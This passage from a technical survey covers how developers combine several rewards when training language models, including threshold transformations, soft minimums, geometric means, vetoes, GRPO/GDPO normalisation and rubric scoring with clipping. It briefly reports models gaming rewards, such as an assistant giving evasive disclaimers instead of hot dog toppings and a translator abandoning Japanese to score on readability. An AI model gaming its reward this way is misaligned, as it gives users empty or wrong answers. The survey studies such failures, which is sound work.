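Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference without applying the nonlinear transformation made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the transformation with a constant reference of 0 did worse than using the original reward.

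### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, let the developer choose the shape of the bend. They start from the Inada conditions in economics, under which a first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and each further piece is worth less. Their transformation of a reward r is

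T(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

T(r) = [(r − τ + 1)^(1−λ) − 1] / (1 − λ) if r > τ

Here τ is the threshold for a satisfactory answer, β multiplies shortfalls, and λ controls how quickly further gains lose value. When λ is 1, the second line becomes log(r − τ + 1). When β is 1 and both λ and τ are 0, the transformation leaves the reward unchanged. The transformation follows the Inada conditions only loosely, because the value of an extra point stays at β however low the reward falls.

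In the main experiment, they transformed harmlessness, left helpfulness as it was, and added the two. With their values of β = 2, λ = 1 and τ = 0, the sound answer about cleaning products scores 1.69, the refusal −0.39 and the dangerous answer −1. But the helpfulness reward has no upper limit, so enough of it can still offset any harm. A dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 8 would score 2 and rank first.

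Maura-Rivero and colleagues started from Google's Gemma 2B for both the trained model and the two reward models. They tried 24 combinations of β, λ and τ, and used a larger Gemma model to compare the answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On test prompts, the larger model rated the model trained with the transformation more harmless in 75 percent of the comparisons that were not ties, and more helpful in 52 percent. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so across all of them that model was rated more harmless in about 34 percent and less harmless in about 11 percent.

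The model trained on the plain sum often exploited both rewards at once. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, it named none, wished the user a great day with a smiley, and added that it was not a doctor. The model trained on the transformed rewards suggested onions, garlic powder and mushrooms.

The table shows the results of removing the extra penalty for harm (β = 1) or the flattening of gains (λ = 0), with the threshold kept at 0.

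| β | λ | Harmlessness win rate | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness win rate | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 55% | 0.52 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 82% | 0.07 | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.65 | 52% | 0.60 | 16% |

Without the extra penalty, the model became evasive and almost never won on helpfulness. This is odd, because that version differs from the plain sum only in giving less reward for harmlessness above the threshold, which should make refusals less rewarding. It is just as hard to explain why, on the validation prompts with λ and τ at 0, raising β from 2 to 3 lowered the harmlessness win rate from 0.65 to 0.25. A heavier penalty for harm should not make a model more harmful than one trained on the plain sum. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings. They report one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may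 be due to chance in training.

The threshold had a large effect too. The next table gives the validation results with β at 2 and λ at 1.

| Threshold τ | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The search selected 0 because it gave the highest average of the two win rates. But the zero point of a reward learned from comparisons is arbitrary. If a harmless answer and a harmful one to the same prompt have rewards of 1 and −1, their transformed rewards differ by 2.69. The same comparisons could have produced rewards of 4 and 2. The transformed rewards would then differ by only 0.51, so the penalty for the same harm would be about a fifth as large.

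It is therefore surprising that a threshold of 0 worked for Maura-Rivero and colleagues when a constant reference of 0 had failed for Wang and colleagues. The shapes of the curves may explain some of the difference. The log-sigmoid curve is practically flat far above its reference, so setting the reference too low removes nearly all the incentive to improve, whereas the Inada curve keeps rising slowly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also searched over thresholds, so they could choose one that suited their reward model. A developer with another reward model would have to search again.

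### Penalising uneven scores

Instead of setting a threshold for each reward, a developer can penalise answers whose scores differ widely from one criterion to another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, do this in a kind of training where the model answers each prompt several times and learns from how its answers compare. They convert every reward to z, the number of standard deviations by which an answer lies above or below the group's average on that criterion. An earlier method, GDPO, averages these numbers. RVPO combines them in a soft minimum,

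A = −(1/k) log[(1/M) Σ exp(−k zⱼ)]

where M is the number of criteria. When k is close to 0, the result is close to the average, and when k is very large it is close to the lowest of the scores. For small k, it is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance of the answer's scores across criteria.

If the three answers about cleaning products form a group, each has an average z of 0, so GDPO treats them the same. With k = 1, the soft minimum gives −0.01 to the sound answer, −0.56 to the refusal and −0.66 to the dangerous answer.

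Montero and colleagues trained models of three sizes on medical questions, using another language model to score the answers on 5 to 17 criteria per question. They tested the trained models on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The table gives scores for the largest size, 14 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs.

| Training reward | Best checkpoint | After 300 steps |
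|---|---|---|
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Lowest z only | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |

RVPO's main advantage over GDPO is that its scores fell less late in training at all three model sizes. At the best checkpoint, the smallest models were almost level, at 0.180 and 0.178. RVPO compares less favourably with one overall score. At 14 billion parameters, its lead at the best checkpoint is smaller than the typical variation between its own runs, and at 7 billion the overall score finished slightly ahead, at 0.160 against 0.152. Montero and colleagues chose k using results on HealthBench itself, which may slightly inflate RVPO's results.

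In a second task, models had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Models trained with RVPO learned the format faster than those trained with GDPO, but the two groups ended up about equally accurate.

Concentrating on the lowest score is risky if that score is wrong. Montero and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion, which made them uninformative. Training on the lowest z alone gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight. RVPO gave it 1.2 times, because a soft minimum still gives some weight to the other criteria.

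A soft minimum compares scores on different criteria, so their levels have to match, as they must for the Choquet integral. RVPO matches them at the group's averages. The developer then doesn't have to choose a threshold, but an answer counts as bad only relative to the other answers in its group. If all three answers about cleaning products were 10 points more harmful, their z scores would not change, and the formerly sound answer, now at −9 on harmlessness, would still come first. With fixed references at 0, the log-sigmoid totals would be −8.1 for the refusal, −9.3 for the formerly sound answer and −13.0 for the dangerous one, so the refusal, now the least harmful of the three, would come first.

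### When the worst sample sets the zero

Multiplying scores also prevents a high score from fully offsetting a low one, but the result depends on where each scale has its zero, as with the Human Development Index. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that arranges products, videos and advertisements for online shoppers. For each request during training, the system samples 32 lists, and reward models score every list for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. The system rescales the scores on each objective so that the worst list in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then raises any score below 0.0001 to that value and takes a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, a list that is the best on three objectives and the worst on the fourth gets 0.0001^(1/4), or 0.1.

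The worst list in a group may be perfectly good, however. The table invents a case with two equally weighted objectives.

| | Clicks | Orders | Reward among P, Q and R | Reward with S added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List P | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| List Q | 102 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| List R | 101 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| List S | 50 | 2 | – | 0.0001 |

List P gets twice as many orders as Q and only 2 percent fewer clicks. It still loses to Q, because it has the fewest clicks of the three lists and so scores 0 on clicks. Adding the terrible list S lowers the zero point for clicks to 50, and P wins easily. Option B caused the same reversal in the government's manufacturing example, but here the options are randomly sampled and change with every request.

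The results are mixed. The team's reward models estimated gains for its method of 31 percent in orders, 29 percent in sales value and 8 percent in clicks over the lists shoppers had actually seen. For GDPO, the estimates were 25, 11 and 15 percent. These figures are the reward models' scores rather than real purchases, and the team doesn't claim the differences are statistically significant. A live test found higher sales, but it compared the whole system with its predecessor, so it can't isolate the effect of the geometric mean.

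Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, also use a geometric mean, but their thresholds don't depend on the sampled group. They train a language model to modify molecules for drug design. It has to improve some predicted properties by a required amount and keep others within a tolerance. A property that needs improving gets the score

s = σ(α(v − T))

where v is its value in the new molecule, T is the target and α sets the steepness. The score is 0.5 at the target. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so this reward ranks molecules in the same order as Wang and colleagues' sum would with the targets as references. The target also has a clear meaning here, because the developer states it in the units of the property.

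Before this training, the model met the requirements for 33.7 percent of molecules. Training on an arithmetic mean lowered this to 24.2 percent. A geometric mean raised it to 39.7 percent, and adding the sigmoid scores raised it to 48.9 percent. Some of the last gain is to be expected, since the targets in the reward closely resemble the definition of success. The same software predicted the properties in training and in testing, so the figures would not show whether the model had learned to exploit the software's errors.

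### Vetoes inside a weighted sum

A veto seems to be the most direct way to stop other scores from offsetting a failure. In *OG-Rank*, Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025) train a model to rank the orders that a clinician might place during a patient's visit. A judge model scores each answer on five criteria from −3 to 3, using a checklist for each. If the answer fails a critical check, such as one for a catastrophic safety problem, that criterion gets −3 regardless of its other checks. The reward is a weighted sum of the five scores, with a weight of 3 for the decision, 2 for safety, and 1.5 each for clinical validity, specificity and format.

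| | Decision | Safety | Other three criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect answer | 9 | 6 | 13.5 | 28.5 |
| Safety veto, otherwise perfect | 9 | −6 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Lowest score for the decision, otherwise perfect | −9 | 6 | 13.5 | 10.5 |

An answer with a catastrophic safety problem can therefore get a higher reward than a safe answer with the wrong decision. The veto prevents passes on other safety checks from offsetting the problem, but scores on criteria other than safety can still offset it.

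The veto is decisive only if a safe answer that fails on everything else still scores higher than an unsafe answer that is otherwise perfect. With a safety weight of w, these answers score 3w − 22.5 and 22.5 − 3w, so w would have to be above 7.5 instead of 2. That would also make every minor safety check count for far more. The developer could instead apply the veto to the total and give any answer with a catastrophic safety problem the lowest possible reward, −28.5. But all such answers would then have the same reward, so the model couldn't learn which of two unsafe answers was closer to being acceptable.

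## What happens when each reward is normalised before adding

RVPO and GDPO both compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt. They take this from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and which developers now use widely to train models on mathematics and code. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, typically between 4 and 16.
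2. A program, a judge or a reward model gives each answer a reward r.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), where both statistics come from the group.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. Rewards of 102, 104, 106 and 108 give the same advantages, and so do 20, 40, 60 and 80. Normalising therefore removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in each prompt's rewards, as well as the unit. Doubling every reward no longer has the same effect as halving the penalty for departing from the starting policy. But rewards of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008 also give these advantages, so a group of answers with nearly equal rewards moves the model as much as a group with large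 differences.

### The reward with the largest spread

Developers with several rewards usually add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how much each reward then influences training. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ that of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a total with a standard deviation of 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The printed ends of the scales don't enter into this. A reward from 0 to 10 has no influence in a group where every answer scores 7.

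Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. When they added the rewards without normalising them, one model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese. It paraphrased an English sentence in simpler English, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6 percent of cases. When the researchers normalised each reward before adding, that share rose to 68.8 percent.

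### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed the same step at NVIDIA in January 2026. For answer j, the advantage is

Aⱼ = Σ wₖ (rₖⱼ − meanₖ) / sdₖ

where the sum runs over the rewards k, and each mean and standard deviation comes from the group's scores on that reward alone. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as the developer adds more rewards.

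Liu and colleagues explain the method with an example of two answers, each scored on two rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.7071 | ±0.5 | ±0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.7071 | ±1 | ±1.4142 |

In the second row, the better answer scores higher on both rewards, but GRPO gives it the same advantage as in the first row. GDPO normalises each reward to ±0.7071 and adds them, which doubles the advantage.

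GRPO without the division also distinguishes the two cases. Liu and colleagues reply that in larger groups GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than either alternative. More distinct values aren't automatically better. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, prove that GRPO can't distinguish answers whose rewards have the same total, and treat this as a fault. But a developer who adds two rewards with equal weights has decided that a point on one is worth a point on the other, so answers with equal totals should get equal advantages.

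One of the examples in *GDPO* is also mistaken. In it, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, so each answer's total is 1. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO would give these answers nonzero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages are all zero, because the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second.

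The experiments are better evidence for GDPO than these examples. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs on a public tool-calling test.

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
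| GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, which may be due to the rewards' different scales. When the answers in a group differ only in format, their rewards differ by 1, while a difference in correctness can be as large as 6. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both kinds of group equal influence, and without it the format groups contribute little. A run with the correctness reward divided by 6 would test this explanation.

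In the mathematics experiment, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so their ranges were equal before normalisation. The table shows results on AIME, a competition for school students.

| | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
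| DeepSeek-R1-7B, accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made answers much shorter and somewhat less accurate, but accuracy fell less with GDPO. GDPO kept more answers within the limit in all 15 comparisons, which covered five mathematics tests and three models. It was more accurate in 10 of them, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the leads of 2.3 and 2.9 points for the two larger models are each less than one problem.

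With two rewards, GDPO raised the share of test cases passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points on four coding tests. When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its answers exceeded the length limit less often.

### An easy reward and a conditional one

With both methods, the smallest mathematics model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference to how many answers exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 clearly increased that number. They conclude that a model tends to maximise an easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight.

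Normalising can make this worse. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right, 15 are short, and the one long answer is right. With equal weights, GDPO gives the long, right answer a score of −2.8 and each short, wrong answer −0.7. Being right adds 1.9 standard deviations, while being short adds 4 because almost every answer is short. The long, right answer still scores lower than the wrong ones when the weight on length is 0.5, and scores higher only when the weight is below about 0.48. This can't fully explain the experiment, since lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had even less effect under GRPO, where a long, right answer scores higher than a short, wrong one at any weight below 1.

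Liu and colleagues' remedy is a conditional reward, which counts only if another reward reaches a threshold. Here, an answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct.

| Answer | Plain total | Total with conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Normalising can't reverse this order, whatever the spreads in the group, because a right, short answer is at least as good as a right, long one on both rewards, and a right, long answer is at least as good as any wrong one. With the conditional reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent under GDPO and from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO, but more answers exceeded the limit, 12.3 percent under GDPO and 29.2 percent under GRPO. Lowering the weight on length then steadily allowed more long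 answers, as expected.

The conditional reward also helps when all the answers in a group are wrong. *EFRame* (2025) points out that side rewards such as length then determine the advantages, so GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer for being short. Lowering the weight on length doesn't help, because if only length varies, the weight multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this cancellation in agents that received an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Varying the coefficient on that reward tenfold left its normalised size about the same, and training collapsed at every setting.

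*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training, also recommends making side rewards depend on correctness. None of the four GDPO variants in its log beat a single combined reward built on that principle. The plain version, with five rewards, failed because the correctness signal was diluted. One of the other three also ran out of memory, so the log is weak evidence against normalising in general.

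### When 0.01 offsets 0.8

Normalising each reward assumes that one standard deviation is worth the same on every criterion. Suppose one answer scores 0.91 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity, and another scores 0.90 and 0.9. The raw totals are 1.01 and 1.80. GDPO gives the first answer +0.71 for accuracy and −0.71 for clarity, and gives the second the reverse. The two answers therefore tie, because the first answer's lead of 0.01 in accuracy counts as much as the second's lead of 0.8 in clarity.

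If a third answer is added that scores 0.1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, the first answer's accuracy lead of 0.01 becomes 0.02 standard deviations, and the second answer's clarity lead of 0.8 becomes 2 standard deviations. The second answer now wins easily, although neither of the original answers has changed.

A weight of wₖ on a normalised reward is a weight of wₖ/σₖ on the original one, where σₖ is the reward's spread within the group. The effective weight therefore changes with the spread, which varies from prompt to prompt and as the model learns. An analyst makes the same error by stretching local scales to fit the shortlist and keeping the old weights. Multiplying each weight by the group's spread would correct this, but it would also cancel the division and restore the raw weighted sum. *Plan-R1* (2025), which applies this kind of training to trajectory planning, argues that dividing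 by the spread distorts the objective when developers have used the sizes of rewards to express priorities.

A small spread may also be mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and two rewards, the first of which the model has nearly mastered. Differences of ±0.05 on that reward are noise, but normalising turns them into ±1.41. Only one answer does well on the second reward, and its normalised score there is 1.73. If it was unlucky on the first reward, its total is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. An answer that did badly on the second reward but was lucky on the first gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83, so it ranks first.

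*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error this causes in the update for a single prompt. With the other quantities in the formula fixed, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem with a reward that falls slightly with each token of reasoning. When all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only through these small deductions, and dividing by the standard deviation gives the deductions as much influence as the difference between right and wrong. The paper's remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. That makes sense for a reward whose small differences are meant to be small, but in the tool-calling experiment it left two rewards with unequal units.

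*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) still normalises each reward separately, but uses a quantile-based method instead of standard deviations. It argues that standard deviations are unreliable when rewards are binary, tied or skewed, or contain outliers. The quantile method compresses extreme gaps so that one unusual answer can't dominate a group, but it also compresses gaps that are extreme because one answer really is much better.

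### The case for normalising anyway

Many rewards, such as those learned from comparisons, have no unit worth preserving. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change how their method ranks the answers. Developers can therefore combine ready-made reward models without rescaling them by hand, and the size of the updates stays stable.

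In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without telling them the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the sampled answers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other measured the model's confidence in its choice of tokens, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When they added the two rewards before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as agreement, and accuracy suffered. Normalising the rewards separately worked better, although the model still degenerated around step 240 without a further safeguard. Nobody could say how much agreement a unit of confidence is worth, so dividing each reward by its spread lost little information in this case.

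Results from image generation are also favourable. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on one or both of two rewards, a learned preference score that mainly captures how attractive an image is and a checklist score for how faithfully it follows the prompt. Training on preference alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1 percent. Training on faithfulness alone raised it by 6.8 percent but lowered the preference score by 2.5 percent. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5 percent and the preference score by 3.5 percent. Using both rewards worked better than using either alone, but these results don't show how much of the gain came from normalising them separately.

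Developers can also avoid hand-tuning by dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a whole batch, rather than over the outputs for each prompt. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use this method for image models in a later paper, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. For one of their models, a batch contains 24 images for each of 48 prompts. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the batch, a lead of 0.01 equals 0.05 standard deviations, even when all the other images for that prompt have identical accuracy scores. Equal weights worked well for both models they trained.

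They still didn't add every reward in the same way. When a detector finds a known exploit, such as garbled text that nobody requested, it cancels any positive preference reward, but passing the check adds no reward. A judge preferred the resulting model's images to the original model's at a rate of 0.635, compared with 0.526 when the detector's verdict was added as another reward. Each figure comes from a single training run.

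The case for normalising rewards is practical, and it is weakest when the developer knows what a point on each scale is worth. The argument that equal variances give each person an equal say doesn't apply to rewards, because no one is wronged when format counts for less than correctness.

### The best of a bad group

Subtracting the mean sets the zero of every reward at the group's average, so an answer can get a positive advantage without being good. Suppose a judge scores wrong answers below zero and gives four of them −3, −3, −3 and −1. Their mean is −2.5. Even without dividing by the standard deviation, the last answer gets an advantage of +1.5, and training makes that answer more likely. GDPO has the same problem on every criterion, because it centres each reward separately.

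Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, replace the mean with a baseline that can't fall below a threshold for correctness:

baseline = max(threshold, group mean)

With a threshold of 0, the four wrong answers get advantages of −3, −3, −3 and −1, so training makes all of them less likely. Once the group's average rises above the threshold, the method works as GRPO does and scores correct answers relative to one another. Garg and colleagues trained models to rate solutions to mathematics or coding problems. Models trained on code did better on mathematics with their baseline than with GRPO, as did models trained on mathematics when tested on code.

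Reinforcing the least bad answer is not clearly harmful. Subtracting the same fixed number, or baseline, from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The baseline matters because each update uses only a few answers. If the model samples four wrong answers, raising the probability of the least bad one concentrates probability on it, while lowering all four moves probability to answers the model hasn't sampled, which could be better or worse. Garg and colleagues think a model should keep exploring at this stage. Their method requires someone to decide which score counts as correct, and they leave that choice open.

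Centring also discards any group in which all the answers get the same reward. If a problem is so hard that every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares centring with a fixed reference, which still gives the model a training signal from such groups. With four answers per group, models trained with the fixed reference solved 73.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 28.4 percent with centring alone. With eight answers per group, the gap narrowed to 85.8 against 81.7 percent, because larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of passes or failures.

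### Dividing by the mean

He and colleagues try to stop nearly mastered rewards from adding noise by changing the weights during training. They weight each reward by its coefficient of variation,

CV = (standard deviation) / mean

calculated over the batch and divided by the total for all rewards. As a model masters a reward, the scores rise and bunch together, so the coefficient and the weight fall. Training then concentrates on what the model hasn't yet learned.

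On tool calling, adding these weights to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 35.6 to 36.6 percent for one with 3 billion. At the larger size, GDPO without the weights did worse than GRPO, which reached 36.3 percent. Liu and colleagues had found GDPO better at both sizes, but on an earlier version of the test. On summaries scored out of 20, the weights raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1.

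He and colleagues call the coefficient "scale-invariant". It doesn't depend on the unit, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the standard deviation and the mean by 10. But adding a constant changes the mean and not the standard deviation, so the coefficient depends on where the scale has its zero, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Because the formula needs a positive mean, they first shift a reward such as correctness, which runs from −3 to 3, so that its lowest possible score is just above 0. For reward models without known limits, they suggest using the lowest score in the batch instead.

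This choice can matter a lot. Suppose half the answers in a batch score 1.5 for correctness and the other half score 2.5. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the coefficient of variation is 0.5/2 = 0.25. For format, 80 percent of answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so the coefficient is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

| Zero of the correctness scale | Mean | Coefficient | Weight on correctness |
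|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible score, −3 | 5 | 0.1 | 17% |
| The printed 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Lowest score in the batch, 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |

He and colleagues state that shifting the scores preserves the order of the coefficients of variation. Here, however, correctness has the smaller coefficient in the first two rows and the larger one in the third, although the answers and the score differences between them are the same in every row. A coefficient of variation measures relative spread only on a ratio scale, which requires a true zero. These rewards lack one unless the developer can say which score represents none of the quality in question.

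## Rewards built from lists of written criteria

A developer can give a reward a more meaningful zero by building it from a rubric, a written list of criteria for one question. Each criterion describes something that a good answer does or a fault that a bad answer has. A judge model checks an answer against every criterion, and the developer adds up the verdicts. The usual formula, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, is

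reward = clip(Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ₊ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, which is negative for a fault, and sᵢ is 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum Σ₊ includes only the positive weights, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores 1. The clip turns any result below 0 into 0.

An answer that meets none of the listed criteria, positive or negative, scores 0, as a blank page would. If the weights are right, zero is therefore a neutral point in the presence-or-absence sense, and negative scores, which clipping removes, mean that an answer is worse than none.

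### What the clip hides

Suppose someone asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining why it is urgent and 2 for asking about other symptoms. It subtracts 8 points for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. The positive weights add up to 10.

| Answer | Points | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
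| Ambulance, dangerous dose | −3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Dangerous dose only | −8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Ambulance, reason, dangerous dose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three merits, dangerous dose | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first three answers range from useless to harmful, but they get the same reward. A GRPO group that contains only such answers therefore provides no training signal. Adding the dangerous dose to an answer with no merits does not lower its reward.

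Clipping can also make a reckless model score higher than a careful one. Suppose a careful model always explains the urgency and does nothing else on the list, so it scores 0.3 every time. A reckless model meets the 5-point and 3-point criteria half the time, and recommends only the dangerous dose the other half. Its average is (0.8 − 0.8)/2 = 0 before clipping and (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 afterwards. Training on the clipped reward therefore favours the reckless model.

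Some evaluators clip parts of a score separately, which hides more differences between answers. On several of its dimensions, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives full credit for a met criterion, 0 for an omission and minus half credit for an error. It then clips each dimension's score to between 0 and 100. With seven criteria, an answer that gets one right, gets four wrong and omits two would score −14, which becomes 0. An answer that omits all seven also scores 0, although it contains no errors that could mislead a doctor.

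*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps negative scores. It argues that a wrong answer that adds fabrications is actively misleading, and therefore worse than an unhelpful one.

### Where HealthBench clips

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the medical benchmark on which Montero and colleagues tested RVPO, uses rubrics of this kind. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), 262 physicians developed its 48,562 different criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points.

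Papers disagree about how HealthBench clips scores, but most of the evidence suggests that it clips only the average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* follows what it describes as the official protocol, which lets the score for a single conversation be negative, averages over all conversations, and clips only the average. *InclusionMed* (2026) and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) do the same clipping on HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark in the same family. However, *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives a scoring procedure that clips the score of every answer.

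Clipping every answer's score at zero, rather than only the average, can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 0.6 and −0.3 in two conversations, while another scores 0.25 in both. The second model leads by 0.25 to 0.15 if only the average is clipped, but the first leads by 0.30 to 0.25 if every answer is clipped. Such cases may not be rare, since *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning* found that a substantial proportion of answers from its models based on Llama 3.1 scored zero or less.

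Clipping the average score at zero has no effect unless the average is negative, so the negative scores of harmful answers count in full. A developer who turns such a rubric into a training reward usually clips each answer's score, because each answer needs its own reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trains on clipped rewards but averages unclipped scores in its HealthBench evaluation. The model therefore gets no reward for making a very harmful answer less harmful until the answer's score rises above zero, although every improvement would count toward the benchmark score.

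### How wording moves the zero

A developer could also have replaced the penalty for recommending a dangerous dose with 8 points for not recommending one. The positive weights would then add up to 18. A blank page would score 8/18, or 0.44, and an answer with both the ambulance and the dangerous dose would score 5/18, or 0.28. No score could be negative, so the clip would have no effect.

This rewording doesn't change the order of the unclipped scores for one question, but it changes averages over several questions, because each point on this question now counts for a little over half as much and a blank page gets credit. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, proposes a normalised score that adjusts for the lowest total a rubric allows, partly so that such choices of wording matter less. For the chest pain rubric, the lowest total is −8 and the highest is 10. Dividing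 each answer's distance above the lowest total by the full range gives 0.44 and 0.28 under either wording. But zero now marks the worst possible answer, so the score no longer shows whether an answer is better than a blank page.

*MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites every criterion as a requirement to fulfil, then subtracts the credit an answer gets merely for lacking a fault. This restores the original rubric's zero point, however each criterion is phrased. It then clips the result, so harmful answers still score the same as empty ones.

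### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge that can answer only yes or no gives many responses the same total score. Developers therefore often use a continuous score, such as the logarithm of the judge's probability of saying "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability of saying "no". This score is positive when "yes" is more likely than "no", and it increases with the judge's confidence in "yes".

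Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that averaging these scores does not give the criteria equal influence. They define the reward gain of criterion k as

Δₖ = (mean score of answers that satisfy k) − (mean score of answers that don't)

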